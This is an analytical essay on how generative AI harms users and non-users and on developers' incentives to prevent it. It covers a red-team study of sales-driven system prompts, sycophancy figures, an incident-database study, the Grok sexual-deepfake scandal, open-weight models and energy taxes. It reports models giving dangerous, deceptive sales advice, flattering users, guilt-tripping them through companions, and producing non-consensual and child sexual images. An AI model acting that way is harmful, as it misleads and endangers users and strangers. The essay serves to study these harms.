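Some developers of AI companions have openly optimised them for engagement. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users. It also describes Replika users who felt guilty about neglecting or deleting their companions, some of which had said that this would hurt them. In the company's figures, customers who stay out of guilt look the same as satisfied ones. The paper presents most of its causal links between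 such designs and lasting harm as hypotheses for others to test.

### Sales instructions, subscriptions and advertising

A chatbot can also harm users when the business that deploys it has something to sell. The business gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users normally do not see. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested eight leading models with system prompts that put sales ahead of safety.

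Petrova and Burden wrote 32 scenarios in health care, finance, law, travel and retail, each with a catalogue in which the most profitable products were the most dangerous for the customer. Each scenario came in five versions, from a neutral prompt to one that made revenue "the only metric" and forbade caveats that might put the buyer off. One AI model played the customer, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the conversations for harm from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure.

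With the neutral prompt, the average score was 1.08. Under the most extreme prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 had no catastrophic failures, GPT-5.2 had them in 2% of cases, and the other six models had them in 17% to 41%. Grok 4.1, the worst, told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged the customer from seeing a doctor. None of the models became more careful as the possible injury became more serious, and five became less careful.

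The best-scoring model was also the judge, so Petrova and Burden checked its scores against those of human raters. They found close agreement and negligible bias in its own favour. A bigger limitation is that the customers were simulated and the harshest prompt was so extreme that few legitimate shops would put it in writing. Some failures occurred without commercial pressure. Under a neutral prompt that told it to put safety first, one model helped a 19-year-old plan a trip to Syria and deceive her parents about it.

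The test does show that developers have a choice. All eight models received the same kind of orders, and their failure rates ranged from zero to 41%. The deployer is to blame for writing the prompt, but the developer largely determines whether the model will obey it. The user on blood thinners can do little about either, because she cannot see the prompt and has no reason to doubt the answer.

Advertising could introduce a milder form of the same conflict. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Under a flat monthly subscription, a developer earns nothing from an extra hour of conversation and pays for the computing. The developer still gains when an attached customer renews, so subscriptions reward attachment more than long sessions. Advertising rewards both, since an extra hour means more advertisements. It also gives a third party an interest in what the user buys.

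Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, see no apparent economic reason for developers to encourage people to use their products less. This fits advertising well but is slightly too strong for subscriptions, where a heavy user can cost more to serve than she pays. It is still unclear how much advertising will change what chatbots say. Petrova and Burden did not test this, and a labelled advertisement beside an answer puts much less pressure on a chatbot than an order to close the sale.

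### What developers have done without being forced

Profit is not the only influence on developers, since they have acted to reduce flattery even though it is popular. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, rising to 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was twice as likely to give way when users pushed back. Anthropic then trained its next models on practice scenarios based on the ways people push back. In relationship guidance, the sycophancy rate of Claude Opus 4.7 was half that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

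Claude did the grading, and Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the whole improvement, because much else changed between the two models. Still, Anthropic published unflattering figures about its own product and reduced a behaviour that many users reward. This counts against the simplest version of Li and colleagues' argument, at least for harm to users. Anthropic may expect a reputation for honest advice to be profitable in the long run, and business customers may care more about accuracy than praise, but a companion app that sells affection has less to gain from such a reputation.

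The timing of these protections helps show how much outside pressure contributed to them. Some came early. Sharma and other researchers had described sycophancy in language models by 2023, before the best-known lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. OpenAI was testing its models' answers about suicide by May 2025. Its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic update. But OpenAI had no release test to enforce that rule. Only after the update had failed in public did it promise one, along with a policy of blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results looked good.

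Other protections followed lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, the month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. Kirk and colleagues write that lawsuits over the deaths of young users spurred urgent reforms to safeguards. But parental controls don't protect lonely adults, and they work only if parents know about them and turn them on.

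Anthropic and OpenAI published their latest rules after these events. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for honest advice that preserves the user's autonomy. The company uses it in training, and in the work on relationship advice, a copy of Claude graded practice answers against it. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values that include honesty, care and human agency, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The timing is consistent with pressure from courts and the press, but it doesn't show what the companies would have done without that pressure. Both sets of rules are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them.

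### Whether adults may choose a flatterer

Adults may smoke, gamble and pay fortune-tellers, so there is a case for letting them have a chatbot that takes their side. More than half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' test wanted one after trying the alternatives. The average harm in the longer experiments was small or absent. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the largest group (45%) came to both like and want the chatbot more, as people usually do with a good product. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings for such conversations may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else. A regulator who overrode that wish would be replacing the user's judgement with her own, and Sharma and colleagues object to chatbots doing something similar.

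The objection is strongest when people know what they are getting. A subscriber to a companion app knows she is paying for affection, but someone who asks a general assistant whether he treated his brother badly probably thinks he is getting a second opinion. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", not recognising that they had chosen agreement. The more objective they thought the chatbot was, the more its flattery swayed them.

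People can also want something now and wish they did not. Knox and colleagues give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. Giving her one satisfies the craving but works against her wish to quit. The people who told Claude that they regretted sending its messages were in a similar position. An optional setting that made the chatbot more critical might respect both of their wishes better than a ban on flattery would.

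Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that such options would be enough, because most people in their test chose the flattering version even when they had alternatives. But nobody labeled the versions or told participants that one would agree with whatever they said, and the researchers suggest testing whether knowing this would change the choice. If people still preferred the flattering version, the case for not interfering would be much stronger, at least where the harm fell only on them. Often it also falls on people who never chose the product. When a chatbot persuades a man that he owes his brother no apology, for example, the brother is harmed too.

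## Harm to people who never used the system

The brother who never gets his apology has lost something because of a chatbot he did not use, but other non-users have lost far more. Fraudsters have impersonated company directors to steal from their firms, and teenagers have found classmates sharing fake nude pictures of them. Li and colleagues base their case for outside enforcement largely on victims like these, so the strength of that case depends heavily on what can be inferred from their 499 incidents.

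### What the 499 incidents show

Li and colleagues took their incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, where people submit reports of AI systems going wrong and reviewers check them. Two of the researchers read the reports and recorded who suffered, how, and why. They practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and settled disagreements by discussion. When a report left it unclear whether anyone had suffered, they assumed someone had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have her dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

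The finished scheme has 41 kinds of harm and 14 kinds of cause, which the researchers grouped by the stage at which each cause arises:

| Stage | Incidents | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and testing | 118 | Invented facts (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | A plausible use that the developer did not foresee (6) |

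These counts add up to 540 because one incident can have causes at several stages, such as when a chatbot generates fake precedents and a lawyer files them without checking them.

About 40% of the incidents involve malicious use, including fraud, defamation, disinformation and sexual images made without consent. In another 80 incidents, people used AI for work that others expected a human to do, as when students use it to cheat.

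Most of the incidents harmed people or groups who had not used the system. The proportion was highest for harms to autonomy, where all but one fell on someone other than the user. This was the most common category and consists largely of impersonation. Most harm to non-users came from what users did, while most harm to users came from faults in the system, especially invented facts. Li and colleagues infer that testing a model in isolation mainly protects the people who use it.

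An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It classified 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system, usually without malice. Li and colleagues think the difference lies in the technology, and they cite research on speech generators in which most of the victims were not users either. That is plausible, since imitating a voice is an obvious way to deceive someone else. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, and the two teams may have defined "interacting" differently. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car has come into contact with an AI system, but Li and colleagues would call her a non-user because she did not do so on purpose. Coding both sets of incidents by the same rules would show how much of the difference is real.

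Li and colleagues warn that the incidents they studied are probably not representative. Journalists favor stories about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. Faults that companies find in their own tests rarely become public, and people who use AI at work without permission hide it. If malicious incidents were twice as likely as others to reach the databases, the true share of malicious use would be 25%, not the recorded 40%. If they were ten times as likely, it would be 6%. Some harms could instead be underreported, because many victims of sexual deepfakes may not want anyone to know.

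The databases also define an incident as a single event, so they largely miss harm that builds up over months. Li and colleagues accept that some of this harm, such as dependence on a chatbot or loss of critical thinking, may fall mainly on users. Their figures are good evidence that generative AI often harms people who never used it, but much weaker evidence of what share of the total harm falls on them.

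### From victims to incentives

Li and colleagues argue that generative AI mostly benefits its users, while many of the most serious harms fall on other people. Those people have only slow and indirect ways to seek redress, so Li and colleagues conclude that developers have little reason to protect them and that outside enforcement is necessary.

The incident data cover only the harms in that imbalance, because an incident database doesn't record benefits. Non-users sometimes benefit from AI too. A patient benefits if her doctor uses it to catch a mistake, even if she never hears about it. But she can't give up that benefit to avoid appearing in a fake nude picture, and the person who makes the picture suffers none of the harm.

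Li and colleagues cite the copyright suits that newspapers and novelists have brought over training data as evidence that redress is slow and indirect. These suits are an odd example, because the New York Times and John Grisham can afford lawyers, and they accuse the developers themselves of copying their work, so they do not have to show that a developer is responsible for what a malicious user did. Someone whose classmate has made a fake nude of her has neither advantage. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for American lawmakers, describes her position better when it points out that relying on compensation after the harm tends to fail people who cannot afford a lawyer, even if it works well for those who can.

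The claim about developers' motives is an inference from who was harmed. Li and colleagues did not measure what any company spends on safety, interview its managers, or compare developers that faced lawsuits with developers that did not. The victims would be much the same if developers had tried hard to stop criminals and failed. In the economics of accidents, the low internalised share for harm to strangers is a good reason to expect neglect, but incident reports cannot confirm it.

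Even if outside enforcement is needed, we would still have to decide whom to enforce against. In the 198 cases of malicious use, a person decided to hurt somebody, and the software may have worked exactly as its maker intended. Li and colleagues recorded only 13 incidents in which a safeguard failed or caused a new problem, and 19 in which a system gave way to prompts designed to make it misbehave. These low counts don't show that developers were seldom at fault, because none of the 14 causes covers a safeguard that the developer never built. If a company releases an image generator with no protection against undressing people, and a user undresses someone with it, the incident fits most naturally under "malicious use".

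### Grok and the undressing of strangers

Regulators faced that question on an enormous scale with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X, Musk's social media platform, can use Grok within the site, and in late December 2025 it gained a feature for altering images and videos. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how users soon realised that they could have Grok undress people in photographs, mostly women and girls.

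The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that Grok produced 3 million sexually explicit images (Eunews, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the same group's estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Outsiders' estimates are uncertain, and some of the images may have been lawful. But even a tenth of the total would be 300,000 images, and an incident database might record the episode as a single event.

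Avoiding Grok would not have protected the victims. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued over such images. According to their suit, abusers took one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs, turned them into sexual material, and spread it online.

The Grok case provides evidence about the developer's own conduct, which Li and colleagues' data lack. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, yet none of its three reports had mentioned Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

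There is also some evidence of motive. Harrison Dupré writes that Musk at first laughed at the images and praised the jump in X's user numbers. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, the Musk company that now owns xAI. Virginia alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in letting people make such images. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) notes that both attorneys general are Democrats, and no court has yet tested their claims. If the claims are true, safeguards would have cost the company revenue, which gave it a reason not to add them.

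But the same case counts against a sweeping version of Li and colleagues' argument. Vergnolle cites another complaint, which accuses xAI of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails". If such a standard exists, other developers already had some reason to protect strangers from this abuse. They may have feared prosecution over images of children or the loss of business customers, or they may have thought it wrong. An argument based on the position developers share cannot explain why one of them behaved so differently from the rest.

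### What the user's guilt leaves open

SpaceX blames the users. It replied to the two states that people had made the material by "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and working hard to get round its safeguards. In July, xAI had sued a man who used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

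The man may well deserve it, but his guilt does not settle whether the developer took reasonable care. That depends on whether the developer could have foreseen the abuse and how much effort the abuse took. xAI plainly could have foreseen it, since Li and colleagues' collection includes many cases of fake sexual images, some from 2023. A developer can hardly promise to stop someone who spends days hunting for a weakness, but Vergnolle describes users who needed only a picture and a few words. The company's reply deals mainly with explicit images of children, where its filters may have been stricter, so both accounts could be true of different requests.

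Leaving the matter to the police also requires the developer's help, because only the company knows who typed the request. xAI sends reports of AI-generated child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. According to Harrison Dupré, the center has said that xAI's reports almost always lack key information, which makes more than 90% of them useless. If a company wants its users to answer for the harm, it has to keep and hand over records good enough to identify those users.

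### What changed, and what regulators have done

X announced in mid-January 2026 that it had taken steps to stop users turning photographs into explicit images. It acted under pressure from several regulators, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation on 12 January. It welcomed the changes three days later but kept the investigation open.

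The fix was incomplete. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) relays a Politico report that the fix did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit material on the service. Users also did not have to bypass a safeguard to get sexualised images. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters for the finding that Grok went on making them even when users told it that the people shown had not consented.

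So outside pressure moved the company, as Li and colleagues would expect, but only part of the way. It is hard to separate the regulators' influence from that of the headlines. A smaller episode gives clearer evidence of what a regulator can do. While investigating, Ofcom found that some accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X, a problem not directly connected with the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that X changed its system immediately after Ofcom raised the problem, without a ruling or a fine. This suggests that a regulator that can identify a specific fault may get it fixed long before it can prove a breach of the law.

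Proving a breach has taken much longer. Ofcom sent researchers to test X and Grok in February and March, according to the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, but it had not yet reached a provisional finding. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January and, as Vergnolle reports, had not decided it by 3 December. Canada's privacy commissioner was quicker, concluding in June that the deepfakes had broken privacy law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

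These delays are striking because Grok should be an easy case. Victims often can't tell which tool made a picture, but Grok's own account on X publicly created and shared many of these. Musk's businesses included the developer, the deployer and the platform that spread the images. Almost nobody defends sexual images of children. A woman whose picture came from an anonymous app would find it much harder to hold anyone responsible.

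Part of the difficulty in Britain is that different laws cover different parts of the problem. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers what users share with one another, what they find through search, and pornography. It generally does not cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person who doesn't share it. Ofcom could therefore investigate how X handled the spread of the pictures, but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. Days later, a new law made it a crime to create such an image or to ask for one. This left the user answerable for making the picture and the platform for spreading it, but not the developer. Britain's data protection regulator is trying to close part of that gap by investigating how xAI developed Grok and whether the company built in adequate safeguards.

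The two American states have also had to take an indirect route. Their suits accuse the company of failing to stop the spread of the images and of misleading consumers about the safety of its products. The second claim concerns the company's customers, and the woman in the photograph may never have been one.

### Getting an image taken down

Most victims of sexual deepfakes urgently want the images taken down. Nearly every American state has a law against such images made without consent, according to *Mapping AI Policy*. The federal Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish them. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

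The law gives victims a quick remedy that does not depend on winning a lawsuit. A woman does not have to find out who made the picture or prove that a developer was careless, but she must know that the picture exists, find where it is posted, and ask each platform to remove it. If somebody posts a different fake, she has to start again. Li and colleagues object that the law leaves the burden of removal on victims, and they want governments to concentrate on stopping people from making the images.

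Platforms have a reason to wait for a victim's report, because she knows whether she agreed to an intimate picture and they often cannot tell. Systems that remove pictures without a report will sometimes take down lawful ones. But waiting burdens a victim who did nothing to cause the harm, and some of the damage is done as soon as her classmates see the picture. Britain has moved towards prevention. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

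Labels help less with sexual deepfakes than with fraud. Li and colleagues recommend tools that record where content came from or detect that a machine made it, and these might stop an employee from obeying a cloned voice. They acknowledge other researchers' objection that a sexual deepfake can do harm even when it is detectable. For example, a girl shown in one still has to go to school with her classmates, even if they all know the picture is fake.

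The removal law also adds almost nothing to the developer's costs. It requires platforms to remove the images and makes publishing them a crime. If one company owns both the generator and the platform, as Musk's does, removal requests may give it some reason to make fewer such images, but a company that only sells the generator can ignore them.

The EU has banned AI systems that create realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or any child sexual abuse material. Members of the European Parliament called for a ban on "nudification" tools in January, at the height of the Grok scandal, and the ban took effect on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

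When negotiators agreed on the ban in May, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explained that it would apply both to apps that advertise undressing and to systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these measures. The label "malicious use" leaves the developer's responsibility open, but under the ban the developer must still provide reasonable safeguards for strangers even if the user is a criminal. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule, since it had not yet enforced those that already applied to X. However, AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* points out that those existing rules deal mainly with how platforms spread such content, so they would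 do little about a generator with no platform attached.

### Models with no operator

All these measures require someone who can be ordered to carry them out. xAI runs Grok on its own computers, so it can add a filter, close an account or switch off a feature for everyone at once. Some developers instead publish their model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download a copy, run it at home and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot see what people make with these copies or recall them.

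Whenever Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make a fake nude, it was built on an openly released model such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. They suspect the same of most websites that offer to undress people, but call this a conjecture because public reports often do not name the tool. Closed systems can also do enormous damage, as Grok shows. A company that controls its model can prevent abuse but may choose not to, and attaching the model to a large social network lets the abuse reach many people.

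Who is running the copy also matters. A website that sells fake nudes has an operator, even if it uses a free model, and a court could order him to stop if he can be found and lives somewhere the order can be enforced. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect. That is too soon to judge the law, but an anonymous website may have none of the European staff, advertisers or revenue that X has to protect. If someone uses a downloaded model at home, the authorities have only ordinary criminal law, and they usually can't act until he shares the picture.

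Li and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for encouraging open release by requiring less documentation and disclosure from open-source developers. One argument for that leniency is that open models let small companies and researchers build things without permission from a few large firms. *Mapping AI Policy* describes a trade-off in which spreading power more widely makes rules harder to enforce. For sexual deepfakes, any duty on developers has to take effect before release. Such a duty could require them to keep sexual images out of the training data, for example, or to test how easily users can remove the safeguards. That might make future models harder to abuse, but it would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

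## Harm spread across society

Someone who finds a fake nude picture of herself online knows that somebody has harmed her, but other effects of generative AI are too small to notice in a single conversation and matter only because so many people use it. A chatbot suggests similar plots to thousands of writers. A reader comes across another doubtful article and trusts the next one slightly less. A trainee has a chatbot write a letter and misses the practice. A firm hires one fewer translator. Every answer uses a little electricity and water.

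The electricity makes a good worked example, because Google has published the figures. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), less than nine seconds of television. It also used 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. Suppose a billion people each send ten such prompts a day. In a year they use

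0.24 Wh × 10 × 365 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh).

That is less than one kilowatt-hour per person. The water comes to about 950 million litres, or some 380 Olympic swimming pools.

The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025. The billion users' prompts would account for less than 0.2% of that. But generating a video or having an AI agent carry out a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If one prompt in a hundred took a thousand times as much, the total for all the prompts would rise elevenfold to 9.6 TWh.

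### Energy and water

Electricity is the easiest of these effects to measure, but the result depends on what researchers count. Elsworth and colleagues included cooling and the idle machines that Google keeps ready for busy periods. They left out model training, users' own devices and outside networks. A narrower method, which counts mainly the AI chips at work, would have given 0.10 Wh per median prompt. They chose the median because it describes a typical prompt, but it is a poor guide to Google's total because a few very demanding requests could use most of the energy.

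According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet data centres' energy consumption grew by 17% in 2025, and that of AI-focused centres by 50%. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). It expects their carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70% over the same period (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). These projections cover all data centres, including those that host email and films. Even after doubling, the emissions would be only about 2% of those from the world's electricity sector in 2035.

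A developer pays for its own electricity, so it has a reason to use less. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google cut the energy used by its median prompt 33-fold in a year. But the company does not pay the full cost of its emissions, and it may not pay for all the new power lines its data centres need. Faivre and Cen (2026) write in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the power company AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. If a data centre uses less power than planned, the utility may recover the cost of the unused capacity from its other customers.

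The IEA points out that where there is spare capacity, a large and steady customer such as a data centre can lower electricity prices by making better use of existing power plants. Where supply is tight, policymakers can decide how to divide the cost of expanding it. Households near a data centre can at least dispute their bills with an identifiable company.

### Whether AI makes ideas more alike

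Nobody directly measures how varied people's ideas are, so the best evidence that AI narrows them comes from experiments comparing people who work with and without it. *Epitome* (2025) repeated a well-known story-writing experiment, randomly giving writers no AI suggestions, one, or five. AI help made individual stories more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but it also made the stories 9–11% more similar to one another. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes the same pattern in several other experiments. Each writer has a good reason to accept the help, and the loss of variety appears only when someone compares all the stories.

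The size of this loss of diversity remains unclear. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared human and AI ideas in five datasets and found the AI ideas less diverse in every one. The gap ranged from a modest 0.38 standard deviations to a very large 5.54. The models were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old. How people use the model also matters. In an experiment on writing metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that the range of metaphors narrowed when AI supplied the ideas, but not when people supplied the ideas and AI polished the wording.

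If different companies' models also resemble one another, switching chatbots will not restore much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto, with 50 answers per request from each model. The researchers converted the answers into numbers that represent meaning and measured how close these were. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%.

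In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that such scores mean little without a suitable comparison. Two answers to the same question share a subject and often a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8, a threshold Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. But neither study collected human answers to the same requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, and nobody knows how many people would have done the same.

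Studies of published writing have mixed results. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from a leading computer science conference between 1982 and 2026. The prose became denser, but its vocabulary grew more varied. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but phrase sharing had returned to its historical level by 2026. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) compared 1.84 million engineering articles with the trends before 2023. Words that soften a claim, such as "may", fell by 13%, and words that strengthen one, such as "clearly", rose by 20%.

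The engineering study suggests that many authors changed in the same direction, but an extended trend line cannot prove that AI was the cause. The conference study is good evidence against a general flattening of vocabulary, at least in one field, but weaker evidence about ideas, which could become more alike even as the words grow more varied. The evidence that AI can narrow the range of ideas in an experiment is strong, but the evidence that it has already narrowed a whole culture is much weaker. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that AI could eventually narrow a whole culture as more people rely on the same few models, which favour dominant styles over others.

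### Trust, skills and jobs

Effects on public trust are even harder to attribute to a model. Weidinger and colleagues note that these effects depend partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts and provide reliable information. The same chatbot could therefore do serious damage in one country and very little in another.

Using AI can improve people's skills or weaken them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. The feedback improved their play, but they converged on similar openings. The tools were not generative AI, and the players chose their own moves before learning from the analysis. A trainee who has a chatbot write every letter may learn much less, so counting how many people use AI will not show whether they are losing skills.

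Counting jobs does not show which ones AI has destroyed. A firm that stops hiring translators may have replaced them with AI, or it may have lost customers. The translators it keeps may also be doing more work with AI's help. Faivre and Cen warn that displacement is hard to distinguish from ordinary productivity growth, and that the effects differ between occupations and over time.

### Why developers have so little reason to act

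Suppose that each of a billion people loses a dollar's worth of time a year checking what they read for AI-made falsehoods. The total harm is a billion dollars a year, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover one dollar. Anyone who sued would also have to show how much checking they would have done without AI, since people had to check what they read before chatbots existed.

Now suppose that five developers contribute equally, and that one of them could eliminate its share of the harm for $50 million. Society would save $200 million, but each person would save only 20 cents, and few would notice or thank the company. Its internalised share is close to zero. If the change also made its chatbot slower or less helpful, customers could move to the other four, and some of the harm would move with them.

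The people harmed by generative AI may also benefit from it. Someone who loses a dollar's worth of time to a chatbot's falsehoods may save many hours by using it at work, and she would not want a court to take it away. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) found that scientists' use of AI for writing rose most where people were less proficient in English. Weakening AI's writing help might preserve some variety in style, but it would also make the help less useful to scientists writing in a second language.

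Local harms are easier to organise against than harms spread across society. Neighbours who share a water supply can organise, attend planning meetings and vote, while a billion people who each lose a little trust in what they read have no similar meeting to attend. The IEA reports that communities are pushing back against data centres, often over electricity prices and the environment.

### What one firm can owe

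A developer accused of contributing to such a harm can often truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose the volunteers who run an encyclopedia can cope with the errors that two companies' chatbots introduce, but not with those from three. Five companies' chatbots are introducing errors, and the encyclopedia becomes unreliable. If any one company had stopped, the encyclopedia would still have become unreliable because of the other four.

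All five companies are still causes by Porter and colleagues' test of causation, because each completes a group of three, which is enough to make the encyclopedia unreliable. Whether any of them is to blame is a separate question. Their duties must also be achievable. No single company can guarantee that the encyclopedia stays reliable, but each can reduce its own chatbot's errors, disclose how the chatbot is used, and help pay for the checking.

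A developer could at least provide information, since outsiders cannot see how people use its product. Elsworth and colleagues show that a company can measure its energy use in detail and explain its method. By contrast, they note, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT prompt without explaining what it covered. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) reports that more than 84% of commercial large models released since 2022 came with no information on energy or carbon emissions.

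Developers could also pay for measurements that nobody has made. To find out whether chatbots' answers are less varied than people's, researchers need human answers to the same requests. Collecting these would cost a large company very little. If several companies shared the cost and let outsiders run the comparison, no company could choose a baseline that made its own model look better.

Who should fix a lack of variety in AI answers depends partly on how hard it is to fix. Jiang and colleagues want developers to change how they train models, because relying on settings leaves much of the work to users. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, and anyone can do that immediately at little cost. If this works outside their tests, a company that builds a writing tool on someone else's model could add such a prompt for all its customers.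 That company would share the duty with the developer, though it may have no more financial reason to act than the developer does.

Firms can share costs without first settling who caused what. Ohio now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted electricity capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Faivre and Cen note that critics see flaws in the rule. But the principle is useful because each company pays for the capacity it asked for, and nobody has to prove that any one company alone made bills rise.

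### Taxes and levies

A tax can make a developer pay for harm to people who will never sue. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that if an activity harms others, a tax can make its price reflect that harm. Ideally, the tax on each additional unit equals the harm that unit does to others.

In the earlier example, the expected harm was 100(1−x) million dollars, and a developer that bore only a tenth of it chose a level of care of x = 0.1. A tax of 90(1−x) million would make the developer bear the rest, so it would choose full care, x = 1. If the government underestimated the harm by half and charged only 40(1−x) million, the developer would choose x = 0.5, which would still cut the expected harm from 90 million to 50 million. But a tax on its profits, with the cost of care deducted, would leave its choice at x = 0.1, because more care would not lower the tax rate.

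A tax that is meant to change behaviour therefore has to fall on something that the company can reduce and the government can measure. Faivre and Cen compare several options:

| What the government taxes | What the tax reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of AI services | Use of models by paying customers | Misses much of the training, and may lead firms to build their own models |
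| Purchases of data-centre computing | Both training and use | Firms that own their data centres may escape it |
| Data centres' electricity and water | Everything that happens in the data centre | Covers work unrelated to AI unless officials can separate it, and firms can move |
| Profits above a threshold | The firms that gain most | Does not distinguish harmful uses from beneficial ones |

Electricity is the most promising target for a tax. Utilities already record how much each data centre uses, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to that use. But a single rate will not suit every place, because using a litre of water does more harm in a drought-stricken region than in a rainy one. A company facing a high tax in one state may also build in another, and a government that already taxes emissions could end up charging for them twice.

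The case for a tax is much weaker when the harm is uniformity of ideas. A tax on the amount of text a model produces would not distinguish between people who ask it to polish their own stories and people who ask it for a plot, although the metaphor experiment suggests that only the plot request narrows the range of ideas. Faivre and Cen also doubt that taxes suit privacy loss and discrimination, because taxing these harms could give the impression that companies may violate people's rights as long as they pay.

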